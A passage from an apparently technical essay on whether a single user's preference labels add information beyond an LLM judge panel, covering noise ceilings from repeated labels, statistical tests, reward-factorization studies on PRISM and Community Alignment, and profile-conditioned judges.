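Waiting until the user has acted on an answer solves this problem, but the user then sees the result of only that answer. The tenant in the earlier invented case sends the landlord one of the two messages and can only guess how the other would have worked. If the landlord fixes the boiler, the message the tenant sent will look like the better one, even if the other would have worked just as well.

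It makes sense to collect both the user's immediate choice between the two answers and a later note on whether the answer they acted on worked, and to store these labels separately. If the two conflict, the user may have learned something in between, so the developer shouldn't count the conflict as noise. Measuring noise requires the user to answer the same question twice with the same information.

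### How often people agree with themselves

*Test-retest agreement* is the share of items on which a person gives the same verdict on two occasions. Few studies measure it with people judging answers to their own requests, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so on a small scale. Its 87 paid participants, recruited online, supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with notes about their lives and preferences. For each question, they compared a personalised answer, written with access to some of these notes, with a plain answer written without them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain answer 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties.

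Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better.

With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones. The true uncertainty is greater because only ten people made all the choices. Some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have answered "about the same" rather than switched to the other answer. The researchers had also picked pairs in which the notes made a large difference to the answer, and these may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary pairs. Still, it seems that even people who say an answer to their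 own question is much better fairly often fail to choose it again within days.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, for cases where someone had rated the same answer from the same model to the same request more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points.

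They sorted the 44 cases by apparent cause:

- In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for a preference, and called the rating a *non-attitude*. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases the rater seemed to have built an opinion on the spot, a *constructed preference*. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
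- Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task.
- One looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled yet.

We can't estimate from this sample how often people are inconsistent, because it includes only cases with a gap of 15 points or more. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretation of each case. The 44 cases do show that large reversals happen on identical material, sometimes when there is hardly anything to have a preference about. A daily user who has to choose between two nearly identical greetings also has little basis for a preference, but will still produce a label.

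Noise can also skew labels in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Similarly, a daily user might tend to pick the longer answer when tired. Because these careless labels follow a pattern, they could be mistaken for the user's actual preferences.

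People can be much steadier when the question is more factual. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and then rate some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. (On a preference scale, though, a one-point move can be enough to turn a slight preference into a tie.)

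### From repeated labels to a noise ceiling

The invented user labels 100 of the 400 pairs a second time, some weeks later and with the order of the answers swapped, and makes the same choice on 80 of them. The 100 pairs are a random sample, because repeating only the puzzling ones would make the user look less reliable than they are. The user waits some weeks because after an hour they may remember the earlier choice and repeat it, even if it was a mistake, and after a year their tastes may have changed.

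A user's *stable preference* on a pair is the choice they would make most often if asked about it many times. Suppose the user departs from it with the same probability e on every pair, and that a slip on one occasion doesn't make a slip on the other more likely. The two labels then match if the user slips neither time or both times:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

The solution is e = 0.113, or about one slip in every nine labels. A predictor that always matched the user's stable preferences would therefore agree with a new label 88.7% of the time. This is the *noise ceiling*, the highest agreement any predictor could reach with these inconsistent labels. The ceiling is higher than the 80% repeat agreement because both labels in a repeat can contain slips, while a perfect predictor makes none.

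The same reasoning gives a better estimate of how well the invented panel is doing. Let m be the share of pairs on which the panel's choice matches the user's stable preference. The panel agrees with a recorded label if it matches the stable preference and the user didn't slip, or if it doesn't match and the user did slip:

0.887m + 0.113(1 − m) = 0.70

This gives m = 0.758, so the panel matches the user's stable preference on 75.8% of pairs rather than 70%. The 400 invented pairs divide as follows.

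| | Label agrees with panel | Label disagrees with panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel matches stable preference | 269 | 34 | 303 |
| Panel differs from stable preference | 11 | 86 | 97 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

About 86 of the 120 disagreements are real and about 34 are noise. On about 11 other pairs, the user really differs from the panel but agreed with it by mistake. The calculation can't identify which pairs are which, but it does give an upper limit on what the user's labels could add. Even perfect knowledge of this user would raise prediction accuracy from 70% to at most 88.7%.

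These numbers are imprecise. With 100 repeats, an observed agreement of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 87%. The noise ceiling could therefore be from about 82% to 93%, and the number of real disagreements from about 63 to 99.

The assumption of a constant slip rate is also false. People rarely slip when one answer is plainly worse but often do when the two are close, as the gap between strong and slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests. If the invented user never slips on the easier half of the pairs and agrees with themselves on only 60% of the harder half, overall agreement is still 80%, but the slip rate on the hard pairs is 27.6% and the ceiling falls to 86.2%. In the worst case, the user always gives the same answer on 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, which lowers the ceiling to 80%. The true ceiling therefore lies between 80%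 and the 88.7% calculated with a constant slip rate.

Difficulty also affects which disagreements deserve attention. If 40 of the 120 disagreements fall in the easy half and 80 in the hard half, all 40 of the easy ones are real, but only about 40 of the hard ones are. The developer can roughly separate the halves by asking the user whether each preference is strong or slight.

A user can reduce the noise by labelling the same pair three times and taking the majority label. At a constant slip rate of 11.3%, this would cut the error rate to 3.5%. On the hard pairs in the example, where the user is least sure, the error rate would fall proportionally less, from 27.6% to about 19%.

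The ceiling also changes how we should read the published results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model trained on some participants' choices correctly predicted the strong preferences of others 72.8% of the time. The study describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. By the formula, that rate implies a higher ceiling of about 85%, so the model may have had plenty of room to improve. But with only 46 repeats, the ceiling could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

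On the same strong preferences, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as an LLM judge with access to the participants' notes, was right 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the answer written without the notes would have scored 55.0%. The judge's accuracy is well below even the lowest plausible ceiling, so the participants' inconsistency can't be the main reason it is so low.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

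Psychologists studying facial attractiveness faced a similar problem. Two people may rate a face differently because their tastes differ or because one of them rated it carelessly. *Once more: is beauty in the eye of the beholder?* (Hönekopp, 2006) separated these two causes and found that private taste influenced judgments of faces about as much as shared taste did.

The method requires many people to rate the same items twice. It treats each rating as a sum of several parts and estimates how much each part varies:

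rating = overall average + item + rater + (rater × item) + noise

The item part is high for things that nearly everyone likes, so its variance measures shared taste. The rater part is how generous a person's ratings are overall. The rater × item part is how much more or less a person likes a particular item than their generosity and the item's popularity would predict, and its variance measures private taste. Random variation from one occasion to the next is noise.

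In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. The figures below are for the half who were told to follow their own taste.

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
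| General generosity of the rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Differences between the two sessions account for the small remainder. Excluding generosity, private taste made up 74% of all taste in art and 36% in faces.

If the women had rated each item only once, private taste would have been indistinguishable from noise, because both show up as one person's unexpected reaction to one item. For faces, the two together account for 43.9% of the variation, about as much as shared taste. Counting all of that as private taste would have led to the conclusion that half of all taste in faces is private, when the real figure was closer to a third. A developer who treats all 120 of the invented user's disagreements as preferences makes the same mistake.

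The study also shows that a group average can be very reliable and still be a poor guide to any one member's ratings. Two women's ratings of the artworks had a correlation of only about 0.2. But the group's average rating had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.92 out of a possible 1, because averaging over nearly 50 people cancels out most of what is peculiar to each. The same averaging makes a reward model trained on a crowd's labels more precise, but that precision doesn't show that the model suits a given user.

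With one user, a developer can carry out only part of this analysis. The user's generosity as a rater doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises both answers in a pair equally. The developer can use the repeated labels to separate the user's stable preferences from noise. Separating private from shared taste would require other people's labels on the same pairs, and the panel is an imperfect substitute because judges make mistakes. On some of the 97 invented pairs where the panel disagrees with the user's stable preference, most other people would agree with the user. The user's labels on those pairs are still useful, but for correcting the panel in general rather than personalising it.

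### When noise looks like private taste

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for individual preferences in Chatbot Arena votes. For each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked 20 language models from that person's votes and computed the correlation between this ranking and the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

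Gârbacea and colleagues compared individual users' rankings with the overall rankings in two ways. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo, a chess rating system that moves points from loser to winner after each contest, the average was 0.43. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture what most individual users prefer.

Each person cast very few votes per model. The average user had about 59 queries, and each vote compared two models, which gives about 118 appearances, or about six for each of the 20 models. A win rate estimated from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a model that truly wins half its comparisons could easily appear to win 30% or 70% of them.

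We can estimate what would happen if all 115 people had identical tastes and every difference between their rankings were luck. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put most of them between 35% and 65%. The expected correlation between true and measured win rates is then

15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.60

If the models were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be 0.45. For someone with only 25 votes, the two figures fall to about 0.43 and 0.30. This rough calculation ignores ties and assumes each model appears equally often, but it means the Elo result of 0.43 is close to what we should expect from people who agree completely.

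The Bradley–Terry result is lower than luck alone should produce, but it isn't good evidence of private taste. Elo ratings show a clear relation in the same votes, so the difference must come from the method. Bradley–Terry is known to be unreliable with so little data because it has no finite estimate for a model that won or lost all its contests. With six votes per model, nearly half of users would have at least one such model even if all 20 were equally good. It is unclear whether this explains the whole drop to 0.04.

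Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed significantly from zero. The useful comparison is with the correlation expected if each user shared the overall ranking and still cast the same number of votes. Another check is to split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If a person's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, that person has distinct preferences.

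Fifty-nine votes are too few to estimate 20 separate numbers for one person, so these results don't show that Arena visitors all want the same thing. A developer with 400 labels can do much better by estimating fewer things. For example, 400 labels would be enough to estimate how often the invented user picks the shorter answer to within about 5 percentage points.

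## Testing whether the user's labels add information

A developer can measure how much information a user's labels add by predicting each new label twice, once from the panel score alone and once from the panel score together with the user's earlier labels.

### Two predictions of the same label

The developer sets some of the user's labels aside. One predictor learns from the remaining labels how often this user agrees with a 5–0 panel vote and how often with a 3–2 vote. A second predictor sees the same votes and can also learn the user's habits, such as preferring short or informal answers. The developer then compares how well the two predict the labels that were set aside.

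Letting the first predictor learn how much weight to give each vote uses the user's labels a little, but it makes the comparison fairer. Otherwise the second predictor's measured gain would include the benefit of weighting the panel's votes properly, which has nothing to do with the user's taste.

In information theory, the quantity is a *conditional mutual information*. Let Y be the user's new label, S the panel score and L the user's earlier labels. Then

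I(Y; L | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, L)

H(Y | S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the new label once we know the panel score. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. H(Y | S, L) is the uncertainty once we also know the earlier labels. The difference is zero if the earlier labels add no information about the new label beyond the score.

We can't measure these uncertainties directly for a real person, only how well a particular predictor does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to a limited class of predictors. For example, an encrypted message may contain everything about an opponent's plans and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to the information a new input adds to a baseline, measured as the drop in average prediction penalty when the input is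 included. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same conditional quantity.

A result holds only for the panel of judges and the predictor that produced it. If the user's labels add nothing with a simple predictor, they might still add information with a more flexible one. If the developer adds a judge that detects when a message is too long, the user's preference for short messages may stop adding information. The added information measured on real labels can even be negative, because a predictor trained on too few labels fits chance patterns and becomes less accurate.

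A predictor that uses only the user's labels can be less accurate than the panel and still contain information the panel lacks. Comparing the two and keeping whichever does better therefore doesn't test whether the labels add information.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding with a standard risk score. The score was arguably more accurate, but the physicians' decisions still contained information it lacked about which patients needed to be hospitalized.

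Alur and colleagues matched patients whose inputs to the risk score were nearly identical, then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair, and repeated this many times. If the decisions had contained no information beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions would have fitted the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The researchers note that the known input can also be an algorithm's own prediction, as it would be for a developer with a panel score.

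The method suits a panel of five because the number of votes for answer A can take only six values, so pairs with the same vote are easy to find. Suppose the panel voted 3–2 for answer A on two pairs. A predictor based on the user's earlier labels expects the user to choose A on the first pair and B on the second, and the user does. Swapping the two predictions makes both wrong. If the original predictions match the user's choices better than nearly all random swaps among pairs with the same vote, the earlier labels contain information that the vote lacks.

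### What the invented user's labels add

Suppose the panel alone correctly predicts 70% of the invented user's new labels, and adding the earlier labels raises this to 76%. We can express this gain in bits by giving each prediction a penalty of −log2 p, where p is the probability it assigned to the answer the user chose. A coin flip has a penalty of 1 bit per pair. A predictor that is always 70% confident, and right 70% of the time, has an average penalty of 0.881 bits, which is 0.119 bits less than the coin flip.

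| Predictor (invented example) | Accuracy | Bits saved per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0 |
| Panel score alone | 70% | 0.119 |
| Panel score and the user's earlier labels | 76% | 0.205 |
| Noise ceiling | 88.7% | 0.492 |

The earlier labels add 0.086 bits per pair. The ceiling, which comes from how often the user contradicts themselves, leaves room for 0.373 bits above the panel, so this predictor has captured a bit less than a quarter of what any predictor could. (In accuracy, it has captured 6 of 18.7 points, or about a third.)

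Bits are worth reporting alongside accuracy because they reveal overconfidence. If the improved predictor were right 76% of the time but always assigned 95% probability to its answer, its average penalty would be 1.09 bits, worse than a coin flip. Bits also show whether the baseline makes full use of the panel's votes. Suppose half the votes are lopsided and half are narrow, and the user agrees with 80% of the lopsided ones and 60% of the narrow ones. Overall agreement is still 70%, but a panel-only predictor that uses the margins saves 0.154 bits, compared with 0.119 for one that ignores them.

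The next check is whether a gain of 6 points could be luck. Suppose that on 100 test pairs, the user's earlier labels fix 14 of the panel's wrong predictions and break 8 of its right ones. The other 78 pairs don't affect the comparison, because the predictions do equally well on them with or without the labels. If the labels added nothing, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. Twenty-two coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time (p = 0.29), so the developer can't conclude that the labels helped.

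At the same rates, 400 test pairs would give 56 fixes and 32 breaks, with p about 0.01 and a 95% interval for the gain of about 1 to 11 points. If the true rates are 14% fixed and 8% broken, a test on 100 pairs will detect the gain less than a quarter of the time. The developer needs about 480 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The invented user has only 400 labels for both learning and testing. *Cross-validation* uses every label for both. It divides the pairs into four blocks of 100, learns from three blocks and predicts the fourth, and repeats this until each block has been predicted once. The resulting p-value is slightly too low, because the four predictors share most of their training labels. Cross-validation also uses later labels to predict earlier ones, which no real assistant can do.

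### Other explanations for a gain

Even a statistically solid gain may not reflect personal taste. If the judges score long answers too highly, almost anyone's labels will help to correct them. The most important control is to replace the user's earlier labels with the same number from *another user*, fit the same kind of predictor and test it on the first user's new labels. If the gain remains, the labels are correcting general errors in the panel's scores, and the developer could collect such labels once, from anyone, and apply the correction for every user. A developer with a single user would have to recruit a few other people or use labels from a public dataset.

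A second baseline always predicts the user's most common answer. If a user can answer "no preference" and does so half the time, this baseline is right 50% of the time, and an elaborate model of their taste should beat that. The invented user must choose A or B, and the software randomises the order, so their most common letter doesn't help predict their choices. A comparable baseline here is a single habit, such as always choosing the shorter answer. If that habit accounts for the whole gain, the developer doesn't need a more complicated model.

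The *crowd majority* shows how well a predictor can match the user's labels by knowing only what most people prefer on each pair. It requires labels from several other people on the same pairs, and the majority must leave out the user's own vote. Otherwise, if the user is one of three voters and the other two disagree, the user's vote decides the majority, so the majority always matches that vote.

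Finally, a *split by time* trains the predictor on earlier labels and tests it on later ones. A random split can put two versions of the same email in both the training and test sets, so a predictor that has memorized the first can appear to have learned the user's preferences. At a minimum, all pairs from one conversation should stay in the same set. A split by time also shows whether the predictor still works when the user's tastes change, but it can leave too few labels for testing. Training on the invented user's first 300 labels leaves 100, and with 100 the 6-point gain has a p-value of 0.29. The developer may need to keep collecting labels after making the first estimate.

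### PERSONAJUDGE: 32 annotators, one at a time

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied three of these controls to human labels. The labels came from 32 professional annotators on an in-house team, so they judged other people's conversations rather than answers to their own requests. They compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose A, B or neutral. Twenty-one annotators did each task, and ten did both. Each judged 100 pairs per task, for 4,200 judgments in all.

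Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud. The researchers then showed an LLM judge one, two, four or eight of a person's judgments and asked it to predict that person's judgments on 60 other pairs. Some versions also included the spoken reasons, a log of mouse movements and clicks, or both. The researchers tested four judge models, for a total of 64 settings.

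| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Plain judge, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with another person's examples | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Judge with the person's own examples, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| The person's commonest answer every time | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Judge with the person's own examples, recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |
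| Majority of three annotators, including the person | 79.8% | 76.7% |

The comparison with another person's examples used the 84% of cases in which at least two people had judged the same pair. In those cases, a person's own examples beat someone else's by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant, so the examples contained some information specific to that person.

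However, the control exaggerates the benefit. On helpfulness, giving the judge another person's examples seems to have been worse than giving it none (47.1% against 49.6%, though on slightly different sets of pairs). The gain over the judge with no examples, which is closer to what a developer would care about, was only 1.4 points.

For harmlessness, the personal advantage grew from nothing with one example to about 4 points with eight. For helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example and barely changed with more. He and colleagues present the advantage as growing with the number of examples, but that is true only for harmlessness.

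Always guessing the most common answer is a harder baseline to beat. On average, the judge with personal examples did 1.9 points worse than this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. Much of the difficulty came from the neutral option, which people chose 44% of the time for harmlessness and 31% for helpfulness, while the plain judges chose it at most 4% of the time. A judge that never answers "neutral" can't get more than 56% of the harmlessness labels right.

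The most direct test used the pairs on which a person disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. Always predicting the majority verdict would get all of these wrong. The judge with personal examples got 36.7% right for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. He and colleagues regard this as genuine but modest evidence of individual taste. It is very modest, because guessing at random among the three answers would get about 33%. When the judge departed from the majority on these pairs, it chose the person's answer 62–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a judge without personal examples might also beat 50%, since one of the two remaining answers is often more reasonable than the other.

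The recommended setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken reasons, did much better than the average setting. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness, and scored 8 to 9 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Because it was among the strongest of 64 settings, some of that lead is probably luck. After correction for the number of comparisons, the gain over the judge without examples remained significant in only three of the 64 settings for harmlessness and none for helpfulness.

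Spoken reasons helped fairly consistently. Compared with labels alone, they raised average accuracy across models and numbers of examples from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. The mouse and click logs lowered accuracy. Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgment and about five minutes more to explain it, so one person would need roughly 45 minutes for eight explained examples. That is a small amount of time to spend if the benefit carries over to a daily user.

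These figures may understate what newer judge models can learn from the same examples, because the models tested (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier) are now old. The annotators also didn't judge any pairs twice, so we don't know how much accuracy the noise in their labels allows. An accuracy of 51% could be far below that limit or fairly close to it.

### Rewards built from shared parts

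Eight examples in a prompt are one way to use a person's labels. Another is *reward factorization*, which builds each person's reward from a few parts that everybody shares. The model gives every answer several basis scores, φ_1 to φ_K, and each user u has a weight for each one:

r_u(answer) = w_u1 × φ_1(answer) + … + w_uK × φ_K(answer)

Suppose two basis scores measure detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they choose A 82% of the time. A user with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of 1, and chooses A 12% of the time.

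In practice, the model learns the basis scores and the weights together from many people's labels, so the scores don't come with names. For a new user, it keeps the basis scores fixed and estimates only that user's weights, which may be just six or eight numbers. With so few numbers to estimate, the method might work with very few labels.

PReF, the version in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible. In the paper's tests, 15 chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The paper measures prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than that of a reward model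 shared by everyone. One of the two datasets was based on PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings from about 1,500 people.

A year later, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for the same kind of structure in PRISM and found none that helped. Their method splits each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal departure from it:

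w_u = w_population + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one shared reward model, so the change in accuracy shows directly what the personal part contributes.

The test included 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment, a larger study of preferences in five countries. On both datasets, the reward fitted to a person predicted their held-out choices no better than the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person. On Community Alignment, the shared part of the reward beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 3 points, and removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

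A shortage of labels per person doesn't easily explain the Community Alignment result. The median person had 225 pairs, and personalization still brought no gain for the 37 people with at least 250, who are the closest match to the invented user with 400. The researchers also tried adapting the model to 60 people who weren't in its training data. Accuracy was 65.4% with five labels from each new person and 66.1% with 50, compared with 66.6% for the shared reward, which used none of their labels.

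A null result could also mean that the method doesn't work, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences to test whether it would detect them. On data with 60 artificial users, a user's own reward beat another user's by 40 points. They then altered PRISM's data so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along one dimension, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per person. The method can therefore detect a strong, simple preference in that amount of data, but they acknowledge that it might miss a weak or complicated one.

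### Why the two PRISM results differ

Both groups used PRISM, but with different labels. Eldagla and colleagues used the choices that the real participants had made. PReF needs different people to judge the same answers, but PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so hardly any two of them did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the participants' profiles, including their stated values and the qualities they wanted in a chatbot, and had it choose between each pair of answers on behalf of 50 participants. This produced about 110,000 artificial preferences.

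The artificial version favours personalisation in other ways too. The researchers kept only controversial requests, and created each pair by rewriting an existing answer to suit a randomly chosen participant. The two answers therefore differed in ways the profiles were likely to predict. A language model playing a role is also probably more consistent than a person. Real participants may not choose the answers their profiles suggest, and two answers from ordinary chatbots may differ mainly in quality, which most people agree on.

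A well-fitted shared model is a tougher baseline when users mostly agree than when they hold opposite preferences. If their preferences are opposite, the shared model has to fail some of them, and any personal model will look good beside it. In Eldagla and colleagues' artificial data, a single shared reward was right 52% of the time and a personal one 91%. On real PRISM labels, their shared reward was right 63.3% of the time. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about the same for ordinary fine-tuned reward models on its own PRISM test, with 63.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 63.4% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

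The choice of metric probably matters least. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks its predictions, so it can improve even when accuracy doesn't. But accuracy rose sharply when Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences, so it can detect strong personal tastes.

Most likely, both results are right about their own data. PReF shows that a few answers are enough if people's tastes are combinations of a few shared components. The later result suggests that real people's recorded choices don't show enough of that structure to be useful, at least for this predictor. Neither group tested its method on the other's labels, which would be the obvious way to check.

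An earlier positive result on the real PRISM labels seems to have been a mistake. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.0% accuracy on new users with about four examples each, against 61.0% for a shared model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored chosen answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%. They say the *LoRe* researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published numbers. It is unclear why the bug would have helped the personalised model so much more than the shared one, since both used the same data.

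*LoRe* also shows that the measured gain from personal weights depends on the baseline. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 labels from each new annotator, Bose and colleagues found that personal weights beat a shared model by 6.2 points when the models were trained on 100 labels per earlier annotator, but by 2.4 points when they were trained on 150. The lead shrank almost entirely because the shared model improved, so some of the original lead came from training the shared model on too little data.

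Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, mostly science and engineering researchers at Harvard and MIT, and learned each person's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred answers tailored to those weights over GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. But the study did not compare them with answers tailored to another volunteer. If most of the volunteers liked the same changes, such as shorter, more confident answers, the win rate could be just as high without any individual differences. The tailored answers were also revisions of the default ones, and revision alone may have improved them.

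Settling the question would require many people to each label many answers to their own requests over months. None of these studies had such data, and researchers still rely on artificial users. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalised reward models on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated preferences.

### How much room there is for a personal gain

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning preferences on three datasets. The best method trained a model on all users together, with a separate representation of each one, and performed up to 6% better than training an individual reward model for each person. That gain shows the benefit of also learning from other users' labels. It doesn't measure what a person's own labels add to a shared score, because the baseline already used them.

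Two of the datasets were artificial. In one, simulated users had opposite preferences by design, and in the other, the "users" were reward models or blends of them. The third contained human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from the five annotators who had labelled the most. On the human data, nearly all the methods did about equally well, including the one with no personalisation. The majority vote matched each of these annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little left to learn about their individual preferences.

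The available gain is the difference between a shared model's accuracy and the user's consistency, which Dong and colleagues call the "room for personalization". For the invented user, it is 18.7 points. In the comparison of eight methods, the datasets with more room showed larger gains, but also larger losses on general tests of safety and reasoning. Tuning a reward model to individual artificial users reduced its scores on these tests by up to 20%, while tuning it to the human annotators hardly affected them.

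An average over many people can hide a large benefit to one person. One of the artificial users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model did poorly for this user, but a model trained on that user's labels alone did well. So the null results from PRISM and Community Alignment make a large gain less likely for a typical person, but a daily user may be unusual, or may know things about their requests that a recruited participant wouldn't.

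Before asking a user for hundreds of labels, a developer can estimate how much they could improve prediction. The developer can also use the 100 repeated pairs that measure the noise ceiling to estimate roughly how often the panel agrees with the user. If the panel matches 85% of the labels and the ceiling is 88%, further labels can improve prediction by at most about 3 points. If the figures are closer to the invented user's 70% and 88.7%, it is worth collecting enough labels to run the full test.

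## Whether judges told about the user can stand in for the user

A judge panel may disagree with a user only because the judges were told nothing about that user. In the invented boiler case, a judge told that the landlord reads messages on a phone might also have preferred the three friendly lines.

*Profile-conditioned judges* receive background about the user before they grade. If they could reproduce the user's choices, a developer could collect that background once and stop asking the user for labels.

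In some studies, LLM judges told about the user agree with people at least 90% of the time, while in others they do no better than always giving the same answer. Much of the difference depends on whether the users themselves supplied the verdicts treated as correct, and whether the judge received the user's preference in writing or had to infer it.

### Four ways to tell a judge about the user

Suppose an invented user likes short, informal messages. A developer could get this across to the judge in several ways:

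- A written persona, such as "runs a small bakery, hates long emails". This takes the user a few minutes, but people leave out preferences they have never put into words.
- The user's conversation history. Nobody has to write anything, but most of the history has no bearing on the answer in question.
- An inferred profile, which a language model writes after reading the history. It is short, and the user can correct it, but the model may guess wrong.
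- A rubric for each request, such as "under 60 words, asks for a date, makes no legal threats". The judge then has an easy job, provided the rubric is right.

Profiles inferred from a user's chat history often include claims that the chats don't support. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a Llama model listed lasting facts about people from their chats, and three annotators checked the lists. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 doubtful items by cause. In 54% of them, the Llama model had generalised from too little evidence, for example by deciding that someone was learning French because of one translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. Many of these errors can be fixed. When a small model trained on the annotators' verdicts flagged doubtful items for revision, the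 share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a sample of 250.

### Turning past choices into a persona or rubric

The user's own past choices can also supply the profile. *SynthesizeMe* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps:

1. A language model looks at pairs the user has already judged, predicts each choice and explains its prediction. The method keeps only the explanations that led to a correct prediction.
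2. The model uses those explanations to write a short persona.
3. The method tries out different sets of the user's past pairs as examples, and keeps the set that best predicts the user's other known choices.

The persona and the examples then go into the judge's prompt. Ryan and colleagues tested this on data from 854 people in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, who had judged answers to their own requests. On the Arena data, adding the persona and examples raised a prompted judge's accuracy by 4.4%. The researchers had filtered the data for requests where personal taste was likely to matter, so the gain on everyday requests may be smaller.

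*P-GenRM* trains the judge to read the user's past choices, write a persona and a rubric suited to the current kind of request, and score the answers against that rubric. Because any one rubric may be a bad guess, the method generates several for the same user and combines their scores. It also draws on users with similar preferences. P-GenRM beat earlier methods by an average of 2.31%, and the extra rubrics and similar users added about 3%. These gains are modest, given that ordinary reward models reached only about 63% on PRISM.

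*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got larger gains without training the judge. Three annotators from different professions labeled 1,000 pairs of answers to real requests. For a small sample of each annotator's pairs, another language model wrote a statement of why someone might prefer the chosen answer. The judge graded the sample once under each statement, and the method kept the group of statements for which the majority vote of the judge's grades best matched the annotator's labels.

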